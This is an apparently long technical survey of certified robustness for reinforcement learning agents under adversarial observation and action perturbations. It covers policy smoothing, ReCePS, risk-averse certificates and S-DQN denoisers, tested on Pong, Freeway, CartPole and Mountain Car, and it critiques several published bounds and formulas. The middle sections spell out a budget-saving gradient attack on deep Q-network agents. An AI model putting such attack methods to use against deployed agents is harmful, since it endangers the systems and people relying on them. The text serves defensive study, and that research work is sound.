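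The difference can be large for a very good agent. Suppose an agent won all 10,000 sampled games of Pong 21 to 0. Under the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, it could still lose 21 to 0 in up to 1.36% of games. At B = σ, an attacker could raise that share to 11%, which lowers the guaranteed average to about 16.2 points. With Clopper-Pearson limits for the 42 possible thresholds, the share is at most 0.07%. The attacker could raise it to 1.4%, which gives a guaranteed average of about 20.4 points. For probabilities near one half, the Clopper-Pearson limits are slightly wider because each has to meet the stricter error rate.

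An extension of the one-step game shows that applying the theorem separately at each score does not make the guarantee too cautious, even though the worst attack could differ from one threshold to another. In the example with scores from 0 to 3, the agent now has four actions, one for each score. It again looks only at the first coordinate and measures how far the noisy value lies above the true one. It scores 3 if the difference is negative, 2 if it lies between 0 and 0.84σ, 1 if it lies between 0.84σ and 1.64σ, and 0 if it is larger.

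Without an attack, these scores have the distribution in the table. A single shift of σ lowers the probabilities at all three thresholds to their bounds, and the agent's average score falls to 1.34. The same construction works for any distribution of returns, with one action for each possible return. So no method that uses only the return distribution, the noise level and the episode budget can guarantee a higher average.

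## Policy smoothing tested: Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and Mountain Car

Even the best possible bound can be too low to be useful in a given game. Kumar and colleagues tested their bound on Pong, Freeway and two small control tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, the agent drives a car too underpowered to climb straight out of a valley, so it has to roll back and forth to gain speed.

The agents for Pong, Freeway and CartPole are deep Q-networks. In Mountain Car, the agent chooses a force from a continuous range, so it cannot compare the Q-values of all its options. Kumar and colleagues therefore used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to output an action and another to estimate that action's Q-value.

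### The games and their rewards

Kumar and colleagues added noise to the observations during both training and play, so that the networks would learn to cope with it. They tested the agent at regular intervals during training and kept the version that scored best. Training on Freeway was unstable, so they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best one. This selection doesn't bias the certificates, because they computed each one from 10,000 new episodes, at 95% confidence.

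Most of the games were shortened or simplified. The table lists the versions used and the time it took to play 10,000 episodes on one graphics processor.

| Game | Input to the network | Reward | Training steps | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round Pong | last 4 frames | 1 for winning the point, 0 for losing it | 10 million | 1.1 to 1.3 hours |
| Full Pong | last 4 frames | score when one side reaches 21 | 10 million | 11 to 13 hours |
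| Freeway | last 4 frames | 1 per crossing, within 250 steps | 10 million | 3.8 hours |
| CartPole | last 5 readings, or only the latest | 1 for each step the pole stays up, at most 200 | 500,000 | 20 to 33 minutes |
| Mountain Car | position and speed of the car | 1 for reaching the goal, 0 otherwise | 300,000 | 1.9 to 2.5 hours |

One-round Pong ends when either side scores, typically after about 100 steps. Each episode of one-round Pong or Mountain Car either succeeds or fails, so the average return in both games is the probability of success, which the theorem bounds directly.

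The original Atari games are deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same result. An agent could therefore memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen. Observation perturbations could not harm such an agent, so its certificate would be perfect but worthless. To make the agent watch the screen, Kumar and colleagues used versions of the games with "sticky" actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move instead of the new one. CROP-LoRE cannot use sticky actions because its tree search needs a deterministic game.

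### Why each frame counts only once

An Atari agent acts on the last four frames, so every frame appears in four successive observations. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker change a frame only once, when it is new. The agent then adds noise to the frame, stores the result and reuses it unchanged for the next three decisions. They consider this limit on the attacker realistic because an attacker who can tamper with an agent's observations may not have access to its memory.

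The rule also changes how large an attack a given episode budget covers. Suppose an attacker perturbs one frame by a length of 0.1. If the frame counts once, this uses 0.1 of the budget. If every four-frame observation counts as a separate input, the same change appears four times and uses 0.1 × √4 = 0.2. A certificate for the same B therefore covers frame changes twice as large when each frame counts once. For the CartPole agent with five readings, the factor is √5, or about 2.2. The attack of Huang and colleagues, repeated on every frame for 500 steps, uses a budget of about 1.9 when each frame counts once and 3.8 when each observation counts separately.

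The agent must also reuse each frame's noise. If it drew new noise each time it looked at a stored frame, it would see the attacker's perturbation to that frame under four independent noise samples instead of one. The density ratio in the proof would then contain four terms for the same perturbation, and the certificate would cover perturbations only half as large.

The theorem does not cover an attacker who can edit stored frames. The agent draws the noise for each frame before storing it, so this attacker may know that noise.

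### An attack that saves its budget

Most attacks on agents perturb every observation up to a fixed limit. With an episode budget, that would waste much of the budget on frames in which the agent's move hardly matters. Kumar and colleagues built an attack that waits for costly mistakes. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It computes the Q-values of all actions for the true observation. Actions whose value is at least λ_Q below the best one become targets, where λ_Q is a threshold fixed in advance.
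2. For each target, it starts from the true frame and changes it in steps of length 0.01, following the gradient that makes the target more likely. It stops as soon as the agent would choose the target, or gives up if the remaining budget does not stretch that far.
3. Of the targets it has reached, it picks the one with the lowest Q-value and shows the agent the corresponding frame. If it has reached none, it leaves the frame alone and saves the whole budget for later.

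A perturbation of length ℓ reduces the remaining budget from B to √(B² − ℓ²). With B = 0.5, a first perturbation of length 0.3 leaves 0.4. A second of the same length leaves 0.26, which is too little for a third perturbation of that length.

The attack has to keep two sets of recent frames. It uses the true frames to estimate how bad an action would be, and the frames already stored in the agent's memory to predict what the agent will do.

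The attacker may use up its budget on small errors early in the episode if the threshold is low, and may never attack if it is high. Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in one-round Pong, where a win is worth 1, and thresholds between 4 and 10 in CartPole with five readings. For each budget, they report the agent's average score over 1,000 episodes at the threshold that hurt it most.

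Mountain Car's actions are continuous, so the attack has no boundary between actions at which to stop. Instead, it minimises the Q-value of the force the agent will choose, plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the perturbation. The penalty keeps the attacker from using much of the budget for a small reduction in the Q-value. This version takes 100 gradient steps per frame. An episode takes 20 to 44 seconds with the attack and less than one second without it, so Kumar and colleagues ran only 250 episodes.

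Neither version of the attack plans ahead. Against DQN agents, it always picks the reachable action with the lowest Q-value, even when a nearly equally bad action would use a fraction of the budget. It also relies on Q-values, which estimate the return if the agent plays well afterwards. A cleverer attacker could set up a position where causing several later mistakes takes little of the budget.

### Guaranteed scores above measured ones

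In one-round Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed win rate is higher than the win rate of undefended agents under this attack. In CartPole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed performance also exceeds that of undefended agents under attack at larger budgets, both with five readings and with one. At very small budgets, an undefended agent can still do better because no noise is added to its observations.

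This comparison favours the undefended agent, because its score is measured under one particular attack, while the smoothed agent's score is a proved minimum against every attack within the budget. A stronger attack could only lower the undefended agent's score, so the weaknesses of the attack do not affect the conclusion.

The comparison is limited because the undefended agents are ordinary DQNs trained without noise. Kumar and colleagues do not compare the smoothed agents with SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN, which resist attacks far better than an ordinary DQN. The smoothed agents, unlike the undefended ones, had noise added both in training and in play. A network trained with noise but playing without it might also have resisted the attack, although it would have had no certificate.

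For games with a yes-or-no result, the theorem guarantees that an agent that wins 99% of its points under noise will still win at least half of them for perturbation budgets up to B = 2.33σ. An attacker can spread this budget evenly over a 100-step point, perturbing each frame by about 0.23σ, or put the full 2.33σ into one decisive frame.

In CartPole, an undefended agent given five readings was also much more vulnerable to attack than one given a single reading. Each reading consists of four numbers that fully describe the cart and pole, so the latest one is enough to solve the task. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a Q-function learned from 20 inputs is more complex than one learned from four, and so easier to attack. The extra readings may be useful to a smoothed agent, because its network can average out some of the noise across them.

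### Attacks on the smoothed agents

Kumar and colleagues also tested the smoothed agents against an attack adapted to the noise. Wherever the original attack uses a Q-value or its gradient, the adapted one uses an average over 128 noisy copies, with the same 128 noise samples kept throughout the search for each perturbation. It also has access to the actual noise in the agent's stored frames. Even with these changes, the attack did far less damage than the theorem allows.

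Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak. A loose bound would not be surprising, because Pong is much less fragile than the one-step game for which the bound is tight.

There are also good reasons to suspect that the attack is poorly suited to a policy that acts on a single noisy copy of each frame. Researchers developed its averaging technique for smoothed image classifiers, which base their answer on many noisy copies and give the wrong answer once a perturbation moves the average across the boundary. A single-draw policy may still make the right move, depending on the noise it draws. The attack stops as soon as the target action has the highest average Q-value, so the agent may make the intended mistake only about half the time. The perturbation uses the same amount of the attacker's budget either way. Making the mistake nearly certain would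 take a much larger perturbation, which would use more of the budget.

Sun and colleagues' smoothed Freeway agent also looked robust until a better attack cut its score sharply. The true worst-case score for Kumar and colleagues' agents lies somewhere between the guaranteed score and the much higher scores they measured.

Later experiments seem to suggest that the bound is loose, but they do not settle the question. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on CartPole, Freeway and Mountain Car with the same rule for frames and the same number of episodes, at 99% confidence. They report higher guarantees than policy smoothing, most clearly on Freeway, with a smaller advantage at high noise levels. However, a valid method using the same information can improve on policy smoothing only by making a smaller correction for sampling error.

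Attacks can still be informative at budgets for which no guarantee exists. The code released with *ReCePS* reuses some of Kumar and colleagues' programs, and its sample command for attacking a smoothed Freeway agent sets the noise to 2.55 and the budget to 102. These values appear to use a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which would make them σ = 0.01 and B = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees practically nothing when the budget is forty times the noise level, so any evidence that the agent is robust to this attack would be purely empirical.

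### Why the guarantee fails in a full game of Pong

When Kumar and colleagues certified the final score of a full game of Pong, played to 21, the guaranteed score was no longer higher than the score of an undefended agent under attack. They call the certificate vacuous and present it as a failure of their technique.

The paper attributes the failure to the structure of the game. The theorem must cover environments where one early perturbation spoils every later reward. In Pong, however, a lost point has little effect on the next one, because the ball restarts from a new position and only its momentum and the paddle positions carry over. An attacker therefore has to attack in many rounds to lower the final score substantially.

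If an attacker needs a budget of b to hurt the agent in one round, it needs b√n to do the same in n rounds, because the squared lengths of the perturbations add up. A certificate that covers this attack must hold for a budget √n times as large. The guarantee depends on B/σ, the ratio of the budget to the noise, so keeping the same guarantee requires √n times as much noise. But the agent has to find the same small ball in every round, so it tolerates no more noise in a long game than in a short one.

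Suppose a smoothed agent plays a match of 25 rounds and wins each round independently with probability 95%. An attacker spends a budget of σ on every round, which adds up to 5σ. Applied to each round separately, the theorem guarantees a win rate of 74%, or 18.5 rounds on average.

The certificate for the match as a whole is much worse. Suppose the agent wins all 25 rounds in each of 10,000 sampled matches. Under the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz correction, it might still lose every round in 1.36% of matches, and an attacker with a budget of 5σ could raise that share to 99.7%. The guaranteed average is then less than a tenth of a round per match. Clopper-Pearson limits would raise it to about one round.

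So the structure of the game is only part of the explanation. If the probabilities in this example were known exactly, the theorem would guarantee an average of more than 15 rounds at the same budget, not far below 18.5. Because the rounds are independent, very bad results are extremely rare. The agent would lose ten or more of its 25 rounds in only about one match in six million, and even an attacker with a budget of 5σ could not make such a result certain. But 10,000 matches are too few to establish that an event is that rare. At 5σ, guaranteeing a 50% chance of reaching any given score would take about ten million matches, with the agent reaching that score in every one. At the speed of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, playing that many full games of Pong would take more than a year.

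The other games suit the theorem better. In CartPole, the reward is zero once the pole tips too far, so one early mistake can lose all later reward, much as in the theorem's worst case. One-round Pong and Mountain Car have only one reward to lose. Freeway is more like full Pong, since each crossing is a new chance to score, but its 250-step limit allows only a few crossings. The choice of games therefore explains some of the success in these tests.

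Kumar writes in *Research Statement* that the certificate "works well even for long episodes". This is true of the formula, which does not include the number of steps. CartPole episodes can also last twice as long as a typical round of Pong. But the claim is not true when the attacker's budget has to grow with the episode, as it must if the attacker can perturb every frame or attacks in round after round.

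One way to repair the certificate for full Pong would be to certify each round separately and add the results. The 18.5 rounds in the example come from such a calculation, which assumes the rounds are independent. In the real game, the paddles and the ball's momentum carry over, so an attacker could use one round to create a bad start for the next. A proof would need a lower bound on the agent's win rate from every position in which a round can begin. It would also have to allow for an attacker who concentrates the budget on the rounds that are easiest to spoil.

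Kumar later found a certificate of this kind for a simpler problem. His dissertation, *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, covers models that process a long stream of data, such as stock prices, through a sliding window of fixed size. The guarantee applies to the model's average performance over the whole stream and does not weaken as the stream gets longer. An altered item can affect the output only while it is inside the window. A Pong agent also looks at a window of four frames, but its moves change the game, so the paddle can still be in the wrong place when the ball arrives, even after the perturbed frame has left the window.

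## Bounds from distances between distributions: ReCePS and its risk-averse extension

Policy smoothing bounds the average return by limiting, for each score separately, how far an attacker can lower the probability of reaching it. ReCePS, introduced in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the average in a single calculation. It limits how far an attack can shift the probabilities of whole episodes, then finds the lowest average return that a shift within that limit could cause. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020) had already used this approach for classifiers, with arbitrary kinds of noise. Mu and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning agents, hoping to get tighter bounds and to certify against other types of attack.

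### Every distribution within a given distance

Let p be the distribution of complete episodes when nobody attacks the smoothed agent, and q the distribution under some attack. The ratio z = q/p is the factor by which the attack changes an episode's probability. If J is the return of an episode, the average return under attack is E_p[zJ], the average over unattacked episodes with each return weighted by z.

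An f-divergence measures the distance between the two distributions as

D_f(q‖p) = E_p[f(z)]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the attack changes nothing, z is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The choice of f determines which changes count most:

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(z) = z ln z.
- Total variation uses f(z) = |z − 1|/2, and equals the largest change in the probability of any event.
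- The hockey-stick divergence uses f(z) = max(z − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0). For λ above 1, it counts only episodes that the attack makes more than λ times as likely.

ReCePS takes an upper bound ρ on the divergence that any attack within the budget can produce, and minimises the average return over all distributions q with D_f(q‖p) ≤ ρ. This set contains every distribution an attack can produce, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on the average return under attack. The set also contains distributions that no attack could produce, which can make the bound lower than necessary.

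### Two numbers in place of an attack

Nobody can search through all distributions of Pong games directly. Convex duality turns the search into a choice of two numbers, ν > 0 and η. For every permitted z, the divergence E_p[f(z)] is at most ρ and the average of z is 1, so

E_p[zJ] ≥ E_p[zJ] + ν(E_p[f(z)] − ρ) + η(1 − E_p[z])

because the first added term is zero or negative and the second is zero. Collecting everything that contains z gives

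E_p[zJ] ≥ η − νρ − E_p[ (η − J)z − νf(z) ]

The attacker controls z, but in each episode the expression in square brackets cannot exceed ν f*((η − J)/ν), where f*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over all y ≥ 0. So

average return under attack ≥ η − νρ − ν E_p[ f*((η − J)/ν) ]

The right-hand side depends only on the returns of unattacked episodes. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid bound, and under mild conditions the best choice gives the exact minimum over the set. Mu and colleagues write the same formula with η divided by ν and shifted by ρ.

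With the KL divergence, the best η has a closed form, which leaves

average return under attack ≥ −νρ − ν ln E_p[ exp(−J/ν) ]

If an agent wins a game 95% of the time, a win earns a reward of 1, and the divergence limit is ρ = 0.5, then setting ν = 1 guarantees a win rate of 0.42. The best value, ν ≈ 0.41, guarantees 0.62.

### From an attack budget to a divergence

To use the formula, we need the ρ that belongs to an episode budget B. For the KL divergence, the chain rule gives it directly, even against an adaptive adversary. The rule splits the divergence of a whole episode into the average contributions of its steps, each computed given everything that has happened before. As in the proof of policy smoothing, the environment and the agent's network contribute nothing. The noise contributes ‖δ_t‖₂²/(2σ²) at step t, which is the KL divergence between two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie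 ‖δ_t‖₂ apart. Adding up the steps gives

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ ‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ_H‖₂² ] / (2σ²) ≤ B²/(2σ²)

This argument needs no special attacker and no rotation of the noise. It also covers attackers who stay within the budget B only on average across episodes, for example by using 2B in a quarter of episodes and nothing in the rest. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does not cover these attackers at budget B, because it requires the limit to hold in every episode.

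The drawback is a weaker bound. The table gives the guaranteed win rate for an agent that wins 95% of games when it is not attacked. The last column uses the Neyman-Pearson bound from policy smoothing.

| Episode budget | KL | Total variation | Policy smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.5σ | 81% | 75% | 87% |
| B = σ | 62% | 57% | 74% |
| B = 2σ | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| B = 3σ | 0% | 8% | 9% |

The hockey-stick divergence does better, and Mu and colleagues use it for their main experiments. For a Gaussian cloud shifted by B, its limit is

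Φ(B/(2σ) − σ ln λ/B) − λΦ(−B/(2σ) − σ ln λ/B) − max(1 − λ, 0)

For the agent that wins 95% of its games and B = σ, the best λ is about 3.14. The limit is then 0.102, so an attacker can raise the 5% chance of losing to at most 3.14 × 0.05 + 0.102 = 0.26. The guaranteed win rate is therefore 74%, the same as with policy smoothing. In a game with only two outcomes, one well-chosen λ recovers the exact worst case.

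### One sample to choose, another to certify

ReCePS estimates the expectation in the dual formula by running noisy episodes. It first runs 1,000 episodes and uses a convex solver to find the ν and η that maximize the bound estimated from them. It then runs 10,000 new episodes, evaluates the formula with ν and η fixed, and corrects for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence.

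The new episodes are necessary because the solver fits ν and η to chance features of the first sample, so a bound computed from the same episodes would tend to be too high. Poor values of ν and η weaken the certificate but do not invalidate it. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds even though the optimisation step in the published algorithm mistakenly sums the terms for all episodes without dividing by the number of episodes.

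Hoeffding's correction is 1.63% of the range of the term being averaged. In the example with a 95% win rate, the hockey-stick term ranges from 0 to 3.14, so the correction is about 0.05, which lowers the guarantee from 74% to 69%.

Mu and colleagues also tune λ to get the best certificate. If they compared the final bounds for several values of λ and kept the highest, the 99% confidence would apply to each bound separately but not to the one they kept. Allowing for 20 values of λ would raise the correction from 1.63% to about 2.04% of the range.

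### Why the reported bounds exceed policy smoothing's

Mu and colleagues report higher bounds than policy smoothing on CartPole and Freeway. They attribute the difference to policy smoothing splitting the return into thresholds, which they consider too restrictive because it discards information about the reward. They also argue formally that their optimum is at least as high as the bound from thresholds.

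*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced the splitting method to keep such information. The paper used the distribution of a classifier's confidence scores to get tighter bounds than those that ignore it. With a threshold at every possible return, the bound is already the exact worst case for a known return distribution.

In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 3, policy smoothing guarantees an average of 1.34 at B = σ. The hockey-stick bound guarantees only 1.12 with the best single λ, because each threshold needs a different λ. Imposing the limits for all values of λ together would recover 1.34.

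The formal argument does not account for this because it inserts thresholds into the ReCePS formula, still with a single λ, instead of comparing ReCePS with the bound that Kumar and colleagues compute. It then applies Jensen's inequality, which requires weights that add up to one. The proof uses the probabilities of reaching each threshold as weights, and these add up to more than one, since an episode that reaches 3 points also reaches 1 and 2.

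Sampling error does not explain the gains either. At the same confidence, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives policy smoothing a margin of 1.63% at every threshold, the same percentage as Hoeffding's correction. With that margin and a threshold at every score, the policy smoothing bound is never lower than a single-λ ReCePS bound computed from the same 10,000 episodes. Clopper-Pearson limits often give a higher bound, such as 72% in the two-outcome example where ReCePS gives 69%. Too few thresholds would weaken the baseline's bound, but Freeway has only a handful of possible scores, so it needs few thresholds.

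A more likely source is a condition in the hockey-stick formula. The function f* is infinite above 1, so the bound is valid only if

η ≤ ν + J

for every return J that could occur, including returns so rare that they never appear in the sample. A program that checks the condition only for sampled returns in effect assumes that no attack can produce a return lower than any it has seen. If a Freeway agent made at least two crossings in every sampled episode, such a program could set η = 2 and bring ν close to zero. It would then certify an average of 2 against an attack of any size.

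This would fit the reported pattern, in which the advantage grew with the attack budget and shrank at higher noise levels. Mu and colleagues suggest that stronger noise makes returns more variable and the estimated average less accurate. More variable returns would also bring lower scores into the sample, removing the unjustified part of the bound.

The curves can be checked against the size of the tested attacks. In Freeway, the budget B went up to 0.4 at noise levels of σ = 0.03 and 0.05. Even if an agent reached some score in all 10,000 episodes, its true probability of doing so could be as low as 99.954% at 99% confidence. The guaranteed probability under attack then falls below 1% once B exceeds about 0.17 at σ = 0.03, or about 0.28 at σ = 0.05. Any valid bound that uses only the returns, the noise level and the budget must be practically zero beyond these points. For CartPole at σ =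 0.2 and B = 1.0, the same calculation allows a guarantee of at most about 9 of the 200 points.

For each budget, the computation took 0.016 seconds with ReCePS and 0.039 seconds with policy smoothing on CartPole, and about 0.03 seconds with either method on Freeway. These times cannot include playing the episodes, which took Kumar and colleagues hours for Freeway, so the difference between the methods hardly affects the total time needed for a certificate.

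### Other norms

To handle adaptive adversaries, Mu and colleagues assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation, "to simplify the analysis". Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this assumption for Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget. Up to a constant, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of q(A) − λp(A) over all events A. No adaptive attack can raise an event's probability by more than the theorem allows for a single shift of B, so none can produce a larger divergence than that shift.

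ReCePS also certifies policies against attacks with a limited ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all numbers in all observations. The single shift is again the worst case, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ1 norm. For the same reason, an ordinary ℓ2 certificate for a budget of B already covers every attack with an ℓ1 budget of B. ReCePS uses total variation for these attacks, which gives a weaker guarantee from the same noise, 57% instead of 74% in the first example.

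The published formula for this case is wrong. It gives the total variation as 2Φ(ε/(2σ²) − 1), where ε is the ℓ1 budget, and so yields 0.32 for an attack of size zero. Li and colleagues derive the correct limit:

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

Moving the bracket but keeping the square on σ would give valid but unnecessarily loose bounds at noise levels below 1. At σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the limit would be 0.79 instead of 0.20. Mu and colleagues tested ℓ1 attacks with budgets up to 0.5 on CartPole and 0.4 on Freeway. More noise made the certificates more robust, until it began to reduce the agents' reward.

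For ℓp norms with p above 2, the single-shift assumption fails because an attacker can achieve a larger ℓ2 length by spreading the budget over many numbers. With p = 4, changing one number equally in each of 200 observations gives an ℓ2 length 3.8 times as large as putting the same budget into a single number. A certificate derived from the single shift would underestimate this attack. Li and colleagues state their method for every p from 1 upwards under the assumption that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. They correctly argue that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, but this does not make the first step the most damaging one or limit what an attacker could do later. Their experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, for which Kumar and colleagues' theorem supplies the missing proof.

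### Attacks on actions

An attacker might also change the agent's actions. Mu and colleagues limit how many the attacker may change in an episode, which is an ℓ0 budget. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) had proved ℓ0 guarantees for classifiers with discrete inputs in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, and Mu and colleagues describe their own ℓ0 guarantees as the first for an agent's actions.

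At each step, the agent picks an action other than its preferred one with a fixed probability e, because Gaussian noise cannot smooth a choice between "left" and "right". The certificate uses the Rényi divergence, which depends on the average of a power of z, and Mu and colleagues tune that power to get the best bound.

The agent is protected because, even when unattacked, it sometimes makes the same mistakes by chance. In a game with two actions and e below one half, each action has a probability of at least e at every step. An attacker who forces k actions can therefore make any episode at most 1/eᵏ times as likely, even if they choose which steps to attack during the game. The probability of failure also rises by at most this factor.

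Mu and colleagues tested this on CartPole with e = 0.16 and e = 0.3, for up to ten changed actions. The more random agent had the more robust certificate because forced actions can raise its chance of failure by a smaller factor. Under the simple ratio, five forced actions can multiply that chance by about 9,500 at e = 0.16, but only by about 410 at e = 0.3. If an agent kept the pole up in all 10,000 sampled episodes, this ratio would guarantee an 81% chance of success against five forced actions at e = 0.3, and nothing at e = 0.16. However, it is difficult for an agent to play well at e = 0.3, since it chooses the wrong action three times in ten.

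The first-step attacker is not useful here because it can change only one action. A valid bound must add up the effects of every changed action.

The experiments also differ from the theorem in assigning all of the probability e to the worst action, instead of spreading it evenly over every action other than the best. The two are the same in CartPole, which has only two actions. In a game with three or more, an agent that picks only its best or worst action gives the rest zero probability. An attacker could then force an action that never occurs in unattacked play, and no finite multiple of that action's unattacked probability would bound its probability under attack.

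### Penalising variable returns

An average can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to a measure that penalises variable returns, the exponential utility

U_β = (1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)], with β < 0

For small β, this is approximately the average return plus β/2 times the variance. More negative values of β put more weight on bad episodes. An agent that always scores 2 and one that scores 0 or 4 with equal probability both average 2, but at β = −0.5 the first has a utility of 2 and the second has 1.13.

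Since β is negative, the most harmful attack maximizes the average of exp(βJ). Li and colleagues replace J with −exp(βJ) in the dual problem, again solve for two numbers, and convert the result back to a utility. The certificate uses the same two-stage sampling as ReCePS, at 99% confidence.

Policy smoothing can bound this utility without a new optimisation. A higher return makes exp(βJ) smaller, so one can lower the probability of reaching at least each score to its worst-case value and compute the utility of the resulting distribution. In the game with scores from 0 to 3, the unattacked utility at β = −1 is 1.77. At B = σ, this calculation gives a lower bound of 0.88, compared with 0.79 from the best single hockey-stick divergence.

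### Cautious training and its limits

Li and colleagues also vary β during training, independently of the β they use for the certificate. They trained agents on CartPole and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and certified them for β near zero and several negative values. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, especially for large attacks. In Lunar Lander, the bound for the ordinary average return rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8, and CartPole showed a similar pattern.

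Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a machine that wears out. Its wear runs from 0 (new) to 10 (badly worn), and at each step the agent either repairs it or leaves it alone. A repair costs 2, or 5 once wear reaches 9 and repair becomes compulsory. The best policy is to repair whenever wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. They say an agent that repairs early is more likely to make the same decision when its reading of the wear is wrong. With too much risk aversion, the agent repairs so often that the cost outweighs the benefit, and the certified bound falls again at a training β of −0.8.

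A lower threshold makes mistakes less harmful. If an attack delays a repair planned at wear level 4, the machine still has some margin before the compulsory repair, whereas at level 8 it has almost none. The lower threshold does not in itself make decisions more stable, since an attacker can push a reading across it just as easily. The deterioration rule as printed stops at level 8, so a machine following it would never reach the expensive repair and the best policy would be to do nothing. The simulation presumably used a different rule.

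The advantage at large budgets is less certain. In Lunar Lander, the noise level is 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1, or 20 times the noise level. With 10,000 episodes, a valid certificate is close to the lowest possible return for every agent once the budget exceeds about 0.3, so certificates for cautious agents and others would hardly differ. If the calculation used the lowest sampled return as the lowest possible return, a cautious agent with fewer terrible landings would appear to have a better certificate.

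The printed formula for the hockey-stick limit could also inflate the bounds. It has ln λ/(2B) where it should have σ ln λ/B, which is correct only at σ = 0.5, the noise level for the machine. At the lower noise levels of CartPole and Lunar Lander, the printed formula understates how far an attack can shift the distribution unless λ = 1. The printed sampling procedure also takes the exponential after every reward instead of once at the end of the episode. If the experiments followed these formulas, the numbers for the two control tasks are not certificates. Cautious training may still help, but showing that it does would require recomputing the bounds with the correct limit and the true lowest return.

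## Training agents to be smoothed: S-DQN, S-PPO and CAMP

The guarantee from smoothing cannot exceed the noisy agent's performance when nobody attacks it. Stronger noise reduces the effect of an attack of a given size, but it also makes the agent play worse. Suppose one agent plays for a single point with σ = 0.05 and wins 99.9% of the time, while another uses σ = 0.1 and wins 95%. By Kumar and colleagues' theorem, they win at least 86% and 74% of the time under an attack with B = 0.1. At B = 0.2, the guarantees are 18% and 36%, so the agent with more noise now has the higher one.

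Training can ease this trade-off by making the agent play better under the same noise. If the second agent learned to win 99% of its points at σ = 0.1, its guarantee at B = 0.2 would rise from 36% to 63%. Three methods aim for such gains. S-DQN removes noise from the observation before the network uses it, S-PPO trains the smoothed policy directly, and CAMP trains the network to widen the gap between the score of its best action and the scores of the others.

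### What noise does to an unprepared network

Sun and colleagues developed S-DQN and S-PPO because they found that smoothing an already trained network made it play badly. They took networks from earlier work and added noise only when the agents played, with σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and σ = 0.05 in RoadRunner. The table gives the scores without an attack, before and after smoothing.

| Network | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
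|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −20.8 | 34.0 → 22.2 | 48,320 → 29,640 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 30.0 → 22.2 | 46,680 → 18,520 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 32.6 → 22.2 | 39,620 → 13,420 |

In Pong, agents that had won every point now lost nearly every one. The identical scores in Freeway suggest that the noise made all three networks choose "up" regardless of what was on the screen.

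Smoothing gave little protection against attack. Sun and colleagues average the three games on a scale where 0 is the lowest score and 1 is the ordinary DQN's score without noise or attack. Without an attack, smoothing lowered RADIAL-DQN's score from 0.926 to 0.310. When projected gradient descent could change every pixel by up to 0.05, smoothing raised the score from 0.210 to 0.240.

These results show that networks fail under noise they were not trained on, but the experiments are a harsh test of the earlier methods. Wu and colleagues found that noise levels between 0.01 and 0.03 worked best for Pong, well below 0.1. Kumar and colleagues trained their agents on noisy frames, so the description of smoothing as added only at test time does not fit their work. Sun and colleagues also list policy smoothing as a method for PPO agents only, although Kumar and colleagues used deep Q-networks in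 three of their four games.

### A denoiser in front of the Q-network

S-DQN places a second network, the denoiser, in front of a trained Q-network. The denoiser tries to restore the clean frames from the noisy ones, and the Q-network then evaluates the restored frames. Salman and colleagues introduced this arrangement for image classifiers in 2020 as "denoised smoothing". *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the certificate stays valid. The denoiser and the original network together form one function of the noisy input, and the half-space argument works for any such function. The agent only has to add the noise before the denoiser.

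S-DQN trains the denoiser while the agent plays:

1. The agent adds noise to its observation, cleans it with the denoiser, and takes the action with the highest Q-value. It sometimes takes a random action instead, to explore.
2. It stores the clean observation s, the action a, the reward r and the next clean observation s′.
3. It draws a batch of stored steps, adds fresh noise to each s to get s̃, and adjusts the denoiser D to reduce a loss with two parts.

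One part is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between D(s̃) and s. The other is the temporal-difference error

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(D(s̃), a)

which compares the Q-value of the cleaned observation with a target computed from the clean next observation. The Q-network itself does not change. Reconstruction error alone would treat all pixels equally, although a Pong agent can afford a blurred background much better than a missing ball. The temporal-difference error penalises mistakes that distort the Q-values.

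Training the denoiser took 300,000 frames and about 12 hours, compared with 17 hours for RADIAL-DQN and 40 for SA-DQN. Without the denoiser, Sun and colleagues' agents learned almost nothing, scoring −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 960 in RoadRunner. Agents can learn from noisy frames without a denoiser, as Kumar and colleagues showed in simplified games, but their Atari agents trained for 10 million steps.

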